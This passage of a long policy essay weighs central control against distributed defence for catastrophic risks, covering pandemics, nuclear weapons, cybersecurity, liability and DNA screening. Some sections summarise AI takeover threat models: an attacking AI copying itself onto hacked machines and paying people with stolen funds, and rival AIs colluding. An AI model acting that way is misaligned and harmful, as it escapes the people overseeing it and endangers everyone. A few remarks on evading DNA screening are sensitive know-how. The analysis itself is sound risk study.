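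The WHO example withstands scrutiny best. On 28 March 2020 the organisation posted a "fact check" on Twitter saying that Covid was not airborne (quoted in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*). It began to promote ventilation that November without explaining why, according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. Its website first used the word "airborne" on 23 December 2021 (Lewis 2022, *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*), nearly 21 months after the tweet.

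Japan did better by working independently. Its investigators traced clusters of cases and advised people to avoid crowds, close contact and confined spaces, advice that the WHO later adopted, according to *COVID-19 in Japan, January–March 2020*. However, *COVID-19 lessons learned* notes that many governments denied that the virus was airborne, partly because they relied on the WHO's guidelines. The WHO can only advise, but a world authority with the power to enforce its guidelines could have stopped Japan from departing from them.

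The evidence on mandates is mixed. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, studied 4,629 people in Germany and the United States and found that resentment of mandates could make people less willing to have a flu vaccine. Rains and Richards found that American states with Covid vaccine mandates had lower take-up of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned such requirements. But Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, attributed that result to a statistical error and reached the opposite conclusion. State mandates for health workers were associated with a rise of about three to six percentage points in vaccination, according to *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers*. Researchers can debate this only because states chose different policies, which modestly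 supports Buterin's case.

Buterin presents the laboratory origin only as a possibility, and scientists still dispute it. Even if it were true, it would be evidence against governments in general more than against a single government, because several governments funded the research.

The problems with the Centers for Disease Control's first Covid test kits may fit Buterin's argument better, though he doesn't mention them. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found weaknesses in how the agency developed the kits, and public health laboratories could not verify some of them. When laboratories depend on one supplier, a single mistake can hold up all of them.

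### How many must agree

Under joint control, the important choice is how many parties must agree.

Imagine five controllers of a weapon that might occasionally be worth using, such as a nuclear explosive that could deflect an asteroid. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a use it should refuse, and a 10 per cent chance of refusing a use it should approve. Their mistakes are independent. If three must agree, the chance of wrongful use is the chance that at least three are wrong together:

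10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The other rules work the same way:

| Who must approve | Wrongful use | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | 10% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If any one of the five can act alone, the unilateralist's curse returns. If three must agree, the group is less than a tenth as likely as the ruler to act when it shouldn't or to fail to act when it should, even though no member has better judgement than the ruler.

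If occasions for each mistake are equally common, three is the best number unless one mistake is more than nine times as bad as the other. If wrongful use were a hundred times worse than wrongful refusal, for example, requiring four would be better.

### Shared errors, captured votes and open recipes

The result depends on the controllers making different mistakes. Suppose that half of each controller's 10 per cent error rate comes from false alarms that fool all five at once. The chance of wrongful use under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.9 to about 5.1 per cent. Governments that copied the WHO's advice on airborne spread were in a similar position because they decided separately but relied on the same source.

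An attacker can also capture some of the votes. If one of the five always votes for use, the chance of wrongful use rises to 5.2 per cent. With two captured votes it is 27 per cent. With three, the attacker decides the outcome.

Adverse selection makes this worse. If candidates who would abuse power win each of the five seats 34 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, they hold a majority 23 per cent of the time. Sharing power among five people therefore protects much less against bad motives than against honest mistakes. Filling the seats in different ways would help by preventing one party or one bribe from securing three of them.

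Finally, a vote only helps if its result can be enforced. Buterin proposes that industrial AI chips should run only if three international bodies all sign an approval every week, which could work because the chips would stop without it. But nobody can disable a virus genome that has already been published. Foresight Institute notes that governments can watch for nuclear tests without intruding much on private life, whereas someone could misuse general-purpose biological equipment in a small laboratory. A voting rule can't prevent that unless someone also polices the laboratories.

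### What defenders of a centre reply

Defenders of central control say that its critics forget how dangerous the alternative is. Rival powers get into arms races and wars, and one reader of Hanson's essay calls international war the main engine of mass suicide. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that too little coordination causes some disasters and that a world government might prevent them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many superintelligent AI systems to one, but admit that humans could die as bystanders if the systems kept fighting.

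IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argues that people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having no government, as in Somalia. This is a good argument for having states, but it does little to show that there should be only one, since most critics of world government want to keep existing states.

The more persuasive reply is that a constitution can restrain a central authority. A world authority could require three of five separately chosen bodies to approve any use of a dangerous weapon. It would get the benefits in the table and still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. This design would largely address the worry about one ruler's bad judgement, but it would not restore the free neighbouring states that Caplan thinks undermined past tyrannies, or give people anywhere to escape to if the constitution failed.

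Balances between separate states can fail too. Foresight Institute describes the Peace of Westphalia, the European settlement of 1648, as a balance among dozens of military powers that lasted for centuries and eventually collapsed.

### What nuclear history can show

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of how people handle a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The United States was the only country to have them from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In 1946 the Americans proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not accept their terms.

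Nuclear weapons have been used in war only when one country had them all and nobody could retaliate. In a 1945 *Fortune* poll cited by Foresight Institute, almost a quarter of Americans said their country should have quickly dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. This history seems to favour having several holders, but one case can't separate the effect of the monopoly from that of the Second World War. The United States was fighting that war when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it did not use the bomb again during the next four years of its monopoly.

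The near misses came after rivals emerged. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear weapon because he wrongly believed that American ships were attacking. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, blocked the decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

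Defenders of a single controller can fairly cite both cases, since a controller with no enemies would not mistake a fault for an enemy attack. But Arkhipov's veto is also evidence for joint control, because by the usual account three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and only he refused. Petrov's case shows how an error could spread. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, every Soviet leader would have relied on the same false report.

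Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. If the risk had been a constant 5 per cent a year, the chance of such a long gap would be less than 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower than that. But the chance would be 44 per cent at an annual risk of 1 per cent and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record barely distinguishes between those two. Over the next century, however, an annual risk of 1 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance of nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent.

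The near misses support the higher figures, but how strongly depends on what would have happened without Arkhipov and Petrov. If each incident had an even chance of ending in war, the world had a 25 per cent chance of getting through both. If other officers would have caught the mistakes anyway, the danger was much smaller. Government secrecy also makes it hard to know how many other incidents there were.

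The record is even less informative about the three-of-five rule. Nuclear states have sometimes required several of their own officers to agree before a launch, but each state can still use its weapons without the other states' agreement. No group of rival states has ever put its members' whole arsenals under a lock that only a majority of the members could open.

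## Defensive technology that anyone can use

An effective defence makes it less important who controls a weapon. If a building's ventilation removes most airborne viruses, a dangerous pathogen spreads less easily there, whoever released it. Buterin's programme, d/acc, aims to develop defences like this faster than the weapons they counter, without giving anyone more power over the people they protect.

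### What the words in d/acc mean

Buterin proposed d/acc in 2023 partly in response to e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", whose supporters want technology in general to advance as fast as possible. He agrees that delay often does harm, for example when regulators are slow to approve a vaccine. But he argues in *My techno-optimism* that e/acc supporters' enthusiasm for military technology makes sense only if the strongest country will reliably be on the right side.

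A defensive technology makes it easier to protect people than to harm them. "Differential" means speeding up these technologies rather than all technology. The protection should also be decentralised, so that it works without a powerful authority running it. Buterin uses "democratic" partly to describe software that helps large groups make decisions, such as Pol.is, which searches for points that people on opposing sides accept.

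In *d/acc*, Buterin considers what would happen if people kept only part of the programme. If they spread technology widely but didn't favour defence, they might prevent one group from ruling everyone, but where attack is easy, there would be a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in power permanently. If they favoured defence but let a central body provide it, that body could cause the next disaster, as he thinks governments may have done with Covid. If they tried to slow all technology down, they would lose enormous benefits and whoever cheated would get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons.

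Buterin also thinks that free government is easier where defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours while it left most power to its cantons. Afghanistan is also mountainous but has not had similarly free government, so easy defence isn't enough on its own.

### How the balance shifts

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to do harm with the available technology compared with preventing that harm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked which side has the advantage and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. He suggested measuring the advantage by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. A state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours if defence is cheaper and easy to recognise,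 but even peaceful states have reason to arm against each other if attack is cheaper and the weapons look the same.

By these standards an air filter is nearly ideal, because nobody can attack with it. A vaccine is less clear-cut, since a government that had secretly vaccinated its own army could release the disease more safely. A program that finds flaws in software is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Buterin admits that some technologies are hard to classify, but he doesn't think this undermines the principle.

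Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked a further question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019): who benefits when both sides invest more? They argued that extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. For a simple illustration, suppose a program has 20 flaws. An attacker and a defender each have a probability p of finding any given flaw, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, so the chance of having at least one usable flaw is

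1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]²⁰

This chance is 18 per cent if each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, and 99.7 per cent if each finds half. It falls back to 18 per cent if each finds 99 per cent, and to 2 per cent if each finds 99.9 per cent. Giving everyone better tools may therefore greatly increase the risk before reducing it.

### Clean air

Many ways of cleaning air already work, including filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps. A building's owner can install them without anyone else's permission, and they protect people who take no precautions themselves. They also work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet.

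In 1937, researchers began putting ultraviolet lamps in some classrooms near Philadelphia. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13 per cent of the susceptible children in those classrooms caught the disease, compared with about 54 per cent in classrooms without lamps. Later trials elsewhere had less success, perhaps because children infected one another on school buses. The Centers for Disease Control compared 169 elementary schools in Georgia in late 2020 and found 39 per cent fewer Covid cases in those that had improved their ventilation. Those schools may also have been more careful in other ways.

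An infection's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if the number is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Suppose it starts at 3 and cleaner air cuts transmission by 40 per cent. People can also take a precaution that is 80 per cent effective, such as wearing a good mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus, and 60 per cent of them do. The precaution prevents 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the remaining transmission, so the reproduction number becomes

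3 × 0.6 × 0.52 ≈ 0.94

A hundred cases then lead to about 94 new ones, and the outbreak slowly dies out. Neither measure would be enough alone:

| Share taking the precaution | Without air cleaning | With air cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.00 | 1.80 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.65 |

With clean air, 56 per cent of people have to take the precaution to stop the outbreak, rather than 83 per cent. This is a good argument for clean air, because a government that needs less cooperation from the public has less reason to compel it.

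The 60 per cent figure comes from an epidemic that Buterin imagines in 2042, and the others are also illustrative. They leave little margin, since the outbreak would grow if only half the population took the precaution. The calculation assumes that careful and careless people mix evenly. If the careless 40 per cent mostly met one another, the infection could keep spreading among them at a rate of up to 1.8.

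In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses that better air, immediate testing and stronger immune defences could together cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. He multiplies guessed factors of 4 for air, 3 for testing and 1.5 for immunity to get 18, and says this would stop even measles. Each measles case typically infects 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, so a tenfold reduction, the low end of his range, would not be enough.

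Another problem with clean air is that whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a filter costs a shop $1,000 a year and saves it $300 in sick leave, but is worth $2,000 to customers and the people they would have infected. The total benefit far exceeds the cost, but the shop won't buy the filter because it would lose $700 a year. Buterin takes inspiration from the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water supply. City authorities paid for and ran much of that work, so cleaning the air might need subsidies or building rules, even if no central body operates the filters.

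### Software flaws and the burden of repair

A security key is a small device that proves who someone is when they log in. It responds only to the website where its owner registered it, so a fake copy of a bank's site gets nothing a thief can use, and no central body has to decide which sites are fake. Google began requiring its staff to use these keys in early 2017, and in 2018 it reported that nobody had since taken over any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts by phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details).

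Keys don't help when the software has a flaw, and AI is making flaws much easier to find. In a thread reposted by Menon, the cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth says that AI has tripled the number of flaws found compared with the same period last year. She also says that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before a fix is available.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if they can repair them. In the example with 20 flaws, an attacker had an 18 per cent chance of success when both sides found 99 per cent of them. If the defender repairs only nine in ten of the flaws it finds, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Finding 99.9 per cent of the flaws would lower it only to 88 per cent.

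Repairs can also break the systems they are supposed to protect. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs to PHP, a programming language many websites use. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, and some systems did not restart as expected after the repairs. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources gave the same explanation.

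Some officials and lawmakers went further and thought the rush to repair flaws found by AI had probably contributed to the recent outages in general, according to *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026). The evidence for this is weaker. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, before the PHP alert, and said that AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, and neither gave further details.

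The NSA case shows that a hurried repair can shut down an important system, but the other outages provide little evidence of how often this happens. An attacker who exploited the same flaws might have done far more damage than a temporary outage.

Security software can be a single point of failure, because everyone who uses a product tends to install the same update. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Trying each update on a few machines first would limit the damage, but it leaves the others exposed for longer. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to do this.

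Buterin nevertheless expects defenders to win in the end. If everyone has excellent tools for finding flaws, developers can use them before releasing a program, and attackers who run the same tools afterwards will find very little. He expects some flaws to remain, because it is hard to specify exactly what people want a program to do, and because companies will spend less effort on software that isn't critical. He admits that he is more optimistic than most experts in the field.

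His argument is fairly convincing for new software, since the developer gets to look for flaws first, but less so for software already in use. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than repairing them.

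The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* proposes delaying broad access to AI abilities that favour attackers and strengthening cyber defence in the meantime. That would give defenders a head start, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender. A long delay would also leave small organisations without tools they need. Buterin wants such tools to be widely available, so the two proposals conflict. A short delay to repair the most widely used programs might be a reasonable compromise.

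### Batteries and rumours

For physical defence, Buterin emphasises infrastructure that keeps working when normal supplies fail. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from disrupted supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, a satellite internet service that has helped keep Ukraine connected. But a single company runs Starlink and can restrict it, so it isn't very decentralised.

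A house with solar panels and a battery is a better example. A 13.5 kilowatt-hour battery can run a refrigerator that uses 1.5 kilowatt-hours a day for nine days without sun. The owner doesn't need a working power station, though many home systems shut off when the grid fails unless the owner installs equipment to disconnect the house from it. It is much harder to measure how many lives such systems would save in a disaster.

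Information defence protects people from lies and manipulation. It is harder than cyber defence because people often disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, one of Buterin's favourite examples, lets users of the social network X write corrections to one another's posts. A correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so a large political faction can't get its corrections published by numbers alone.

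Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by about 46 per cent after X's Community Notes system added a note to a post. The reduction over a post's lifetime was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. X also owns the system and could switch it off.

Buterin would also like people to have AI assistants on their own devices to warn them about scams and false rumours. An assistant might be less capable than an AI trying to manipulate its owner, but he thinks the owner would still do better with its help than alone.

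### When one weakness is enough

Protection against viruses doesn't help much if an attacker can take over the power grid instead. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider whether AI systems that obey their owners could stop another AI from taking over. They think attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in software. They think the balance in physical defence depends on the context, and they are unsure about information. They call these ratings speculative.

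Otto and SammyDMartin mainly argue that overlapping defences can fail if an attacker needs to win in only one domain, a problem they call the "single domain theorem". Three independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss only one in a thousand. But if there are four separate ways to take over, and the defence against each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that one domain is enough, but it is still a useful warning against judging a defence by its strongest part.

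Otto and SammyDMartin also point out that a defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacking AI could copy itself onto hacked computers and pay people with stolen money. A security company's AI might have no right to act outside its clients' systems, and a police AI might have to wait for a crime. An army's AI could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war. A defensive AI could, however, have legal access to money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, so having many AI systems could still pose an existential threat even if every one of them did what its owner wanted.

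Buterin concedes that his biological defences would not cover some threats, such as mosquito-sized drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise). He doubts that either could give an attacker a sudden, complete victory. He also argues that defences don't have to be perfect, because a powerful AI might not attack if it expected to succeed only partly. Imperfect defences could deter an AI with a comfortable position to lose, but probably not one that expected its owners to delete it.

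### If there isn't enough time

The objection Buterin found most compelling after his first essay was that d/acc might be too slow. If human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies.

In the epidemic example, suppose builders can fit air cleaning in 5 per cent of buildings a year, and the benefit is proportional to the share of buildings fitted. After six years, air cleaning would cut transmission by 12 per cent instead of 40. Even if 60 per cent of people took the precaution, the reproduction number would be about 1.4 and the outbreak would grow.

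In 2025, Buterin responded to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version, a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while leaving everyone else's defences about where they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install filters and sensors in buildings.

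This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but it assumes that the second AI is on the defenders' side. Developers train their systems in similar ways on similar data, so the second AI might have the same bad aims as the first, or cooperate with it. Buterin himself says the defences work only if the leading AI doesn't control all the local security forces, can't hack everyone's defences at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

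He also accepts that slowing down superintelligent AI would help, because it would give civilisation more time to prepare. He now supports a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware, and has suggested a way to pause it. But he worries that rules would exempt armed forces, which he considers the main source of risk. He thinks limits on hardware can only help temporarily, since an ability that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

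### Making owners pay for weak security

Buterin's other concession to his critics is liability, which makes people pay for harm they help to cause. He would start with an AI system's users, because they decide how to use it. Some users are anonymous or have little money, so he would also consider making the companies that build or provide AI liable.

Vitalik Buterin suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to do catastrophic harm. Owners of computers and laboratories would then have a reason to secure them, and nobody would have to write detailed rules for every kind of machine. This suits d/acc (defensive acceleration) because it encourages many separate defences.

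Liability would work best for moderately large harms. Suppose a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance each year that an AI will hijack its equipment and cause $10 million of damage. Full liability would cost the laboratory an average of $10,000 a year, so it should be willing to spend $5,000 on security that removes most of the risk. If the damage were $10 billion, society's average loss would be $10 million a year. But a laboratory worth $20 million can't lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss would be only $20,000 a year.

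Compulsory insurance would make liability more effective, since insurers could pay larger claims than a laboratory could and would probably inspect it. But no insurer could cover the collapse of civilisation, and the courts might not survive to hear the claim. Liability also does little to restrain armed forces, as Buterin admits. Still, it could improve ordinary security well beforehand, which might prevent a catastrophe.

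### Who pays for shared defences

Liability gives owners a reason to buy protection, but someone still has to invent it, and inventions are hard to fund when anyone can copy them. Buterin sees this as a particular problem for d/acc, because avoiding central control also rules out many of the usual ways to charge customers.

Buterin has helped to develop one alternative, quadratic funding, which gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their donations. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a central fund pays whatever the donations don't cover. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives $100. Someone could exploit this by splitting a donation among 100 fake accounts. Buterin also acknowledges that quadratic funding tends to reward popular projects over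 important work that few people notice.

In his more recent proposal, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time, and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. The jurors make comparisons because he thinks people are bad at valuing things in isolation. In one study, participants were willing to pay about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Otto and SammyDMartin doubt that defence is neglected, because biosecurity, cybersecurity and physical security are already established fields. They are probably right about cybersecurity, since a company that gets hacked suffers much of the damage itself. The same reasoning does not apply to clean air in public places, as the example of the shop's filter shows.

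Balvi, a fund created after a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, has supported biological defence by paying for research on ultraviolet lamps, air monitoring in several countries, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. It requires the projects it funds to be open source, but Buterin wrote in January 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and hardware, were still proprietary. According to 80,000 Hours, Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, offered a programme for defensive start-ups in 2024, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

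By November 2026, AI was helping to find and repair flaws in widely used software. That month, a start-up called Calif used AI to help find a flaw in the programming language Java. Oracle, which owns Java, released a repair, and the US government urged organisations to install it. A company can send a repair like that to millions of computers in a day. Physical defences such as air filters take longer to spread because someone has to install them in each building.

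## Monitoring and enforcement without a single watcher

Air filters and security keys protect people without anyone having to watch for attackers, but some threats may require watching. If a pathogen could get past every filter and vaccine, the best time to stop it would be before anyone made it, and somebody would have to notice what people were doing in laboratories. Bostrom's imagined freedom tags would solve this by letting one authority see everything. The alternative is to divide the watching among many parties and have machines do most of it.

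### Drexler's active shield

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an active shield against replicators, microscopic machines that could copy themselves and spread. The shield would be made of machines that hunted down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He thought a wall would not be enough, because a single breach could be fatal. He expected dangerous replicators to arrive before the shield, since they would be far simpler. Until the shield was ready, he wanted people to experiment only in tiny sealed laboratories that burned their contents if anyone broke in.

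Drexler's clearest example of a shield that threatens nobody is a defence against nuclear missiles. Satellites would fire only at massive flights of missiles and could not tell which side had launched them. No general would command the satellites from day to day, and other countries could inspect their design. Drexler compared this defence to a sea or a mountain range, which protects the countries on both sides.

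The replicator shield was less even-handed. Drexler thought the leading force would probably use its strength to keep opponents from catching up, so the shield would only have to defeat what attackers could gather in secret. He considered totalitarian policing by anything like a modern government "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease", but his own plan also worked best after one side had won.

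### Parts that distrust one another

*Gaming the Future* keeps the shield and tries to do without the dominant builder. The chapter that Foresight Institute published on physical threats describes a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Sensors in many places record how people use dangerous technologies.
2. The system encrypts the data, so that nobody can read it.
3. Software checks the encrypted data for triggers that everyone has agreed in advance, and reveals information only when it finds one.
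4. If the information points to an attack, robots or other machines stop it.
5. The parts of the system also watch one another, and if one part abuses its power, the others combine to shut it down.

Whether the last step works depends on how the members divide force among themselves. Suppose five members hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of it. The four weaker members have 60 per cent between them, so they can overpower the strongest. But the strongest member and the 15 per cent member have 55 per cent between them, so they could take over. The members also need different software, so that they don't all share the same flaw.

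The authors dislike the amount of surveillance this would take and say people should do what they can to fight it. They propose the shield in case such surveillance is coming anyway. As a first step, they want a recorder in every machine that can kill people, including military drones, with the footage made public after a delay. They would accept twenty years at first and try to negotiate it down to five.

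### Three ways to watch one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory orders synthetic DNA for a new vaccine. Under state surveillance, the supplier sends every order to a government agency, whose staff can read it. An experienced official might notice something odd that the rules don't cover. But the agency also learns the laboratory's trade secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell what it does with them.

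The writer David Brin suggested making surveillance mutual, so that ordinary people could watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watched them. In the extreme case, everyone could see both the laboratory's order and what the agency was doing, which would make it hard for corrupt officials to hide. However, a competitor could copy the vaccine, and a government with a thousand analysts would learn far more from the same public data than a citizen with a laptop.

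In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel illustrated another possibility with a bomb-sniffing dog. The dog reveals only whether it smells explosives in a bag, while a police officer who opens the bag sees everything in it. The bag's owner can see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked. For the DNA order, a program would compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones and report only a match.

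| | State surveillance | Everyone watches everyone | Encrypted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read a harmless order | The agency | Anyone | Nobody, unless there is a false alarm |
| Who might notice a danger that is not on the list | The agency's staff | Any expert | Probably nobody |
| Who can catch a dishonest watcher | A court or legislature, if it gets access | Anyone | The other watchers, if the abuse is visible |

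Automated screening depends on how accurately the program identifies dangerous orders. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the program catches nine of those but also flags one in every thousand harmless orders. It would flag about 1,009 orders, more than 99 per cent of them harmless. This would still be an enormous gain in privacy, since people would read about 1,000 orders instead of a million. But the high share of false alarms is a strong argument against letting automated systems act on every match. A telephone call to the laboratory would be a better first response.

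### Calculating with data nobody can read

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three laboratories have 12, 5 and 8 grams of a controlled material, and an inspector needs only the total. Each laboratory splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the numbers it holds and announces the sum:

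| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 12 | 40 | −31 | 3 |
| B splits 5 | −17 | 60 | −38 |
| C splits 8 | 22 | −9 | −5 |
| Announced | 45 | 20 | −40 |

The announced numbers add up to 25, the correct total, and no laboratory can work out another's figure on its own. Two laboratories together could work out the third's by subtracting their own figures from the total.

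More elaborate versions can search and compare records. If someone robs three banks, the police may want to know whose phone was near all three. They have traditionally collected tens of thousands of people's records from the nearby phone masts and looked for names that appear near every bank. Garfinkel describes a 2014 method that gives them only those names, perhaps one or two.

Another of Garfinkel's examples is a way to find tax fraud by looking for sales and purchases that don't match, without collecting companies' private accounts. Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government was already using it. The 2015 paper on the system describes the tax board's evaluation of a prototype, so the government may only have tested it.

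A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Bob hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, Alice could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. Bob ends up confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

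In the same way, a police force could prove that it was still following an approved procedure for choosing whom to search, without publishing details that would help people evade it. Drexler also showed an interest in such methods in a 2024 *AI Prospects* essay, "Security without Dystopia: Structured Transparency".

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA already do some of this monitoring. They need to protect both their customers' sequences, which may be commercially valuable, and the list of the most dangerous sequences, which would be useful to attackers if it were public. SecureDNA, a free automated system, compares orders with the list while both are scrambled. It can check any order of at least 30 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA). Several servers each hold part of the secret key, so no single server can unscramble the list.

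Some laboratories make DNA themselves on a machine about the size of a small refrigerator. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a think-tank report, explains how to screen the sequences they make even when the machine is offline. In this system, which SecureDNA has already built, a central server checks each sequence and issues a digital certificate for it. Someone carries the certificate to the machine on a small device, and the machine makes only that sequence.

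The machines that matter most may be few enough to track. Forecasters consulted for the report expected only about 54 machines capable of making strands of 5,000 base pairs to be sold by 2030, with a range of 11 to 172.

Until recently, screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Science* report. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but doubted that the agency in charge would have enough money.

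The policy leaves large gaps. It applies only in the United States and only to people with federal funding. It doesn't cover machines already in use, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can also alter a pathogen without ordering DNA, and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals.

Congress could extend the screening rules beyond federal grantees, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the text of a law already exists. Other countries may not need a treaty to follow. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

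The screening software seems to be keeping up with AI so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs. Two reliably recognised short pieces of AI-altered sequences, and upgrades improved the other two.

The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent screen, and nine in ten of those would catch a particular dangerous order. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid detection by ordering from one of them. This is why Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want attackers to be unsure which companies would let an order through.

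### ThinThread

Foresight Institute's main precedent for encrypted monitoring comes from the NSA, the American agency that intercepts communications. Around the end of the 1990s, William Binney, a senior official there, worked on ThinThread, a prototype that would have kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

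Independent accounts support this outline. In 2006 the *Baltimore Sun*, citing unnamed intelligence officials, reported that ThinThread encrypted details that identified Americans, automatically recorded what analysts did, and had done well in tests. It also reported that the NSA later used part of the program without the privacy protections. A 2004 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, made public years later with most of the text blacked out, criticised the NSA's work on Trailblazer, the much larger project the agency had preferred.

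People disagree about why ThinThread ended. Its supporters blame the NSA's preference for a big project run by contractors. Michael Hayden, the agency's director at the time, later wrote that parts of ThinThread were elegant but that it could not handle enough data. Much of the technical evidence is still secret, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

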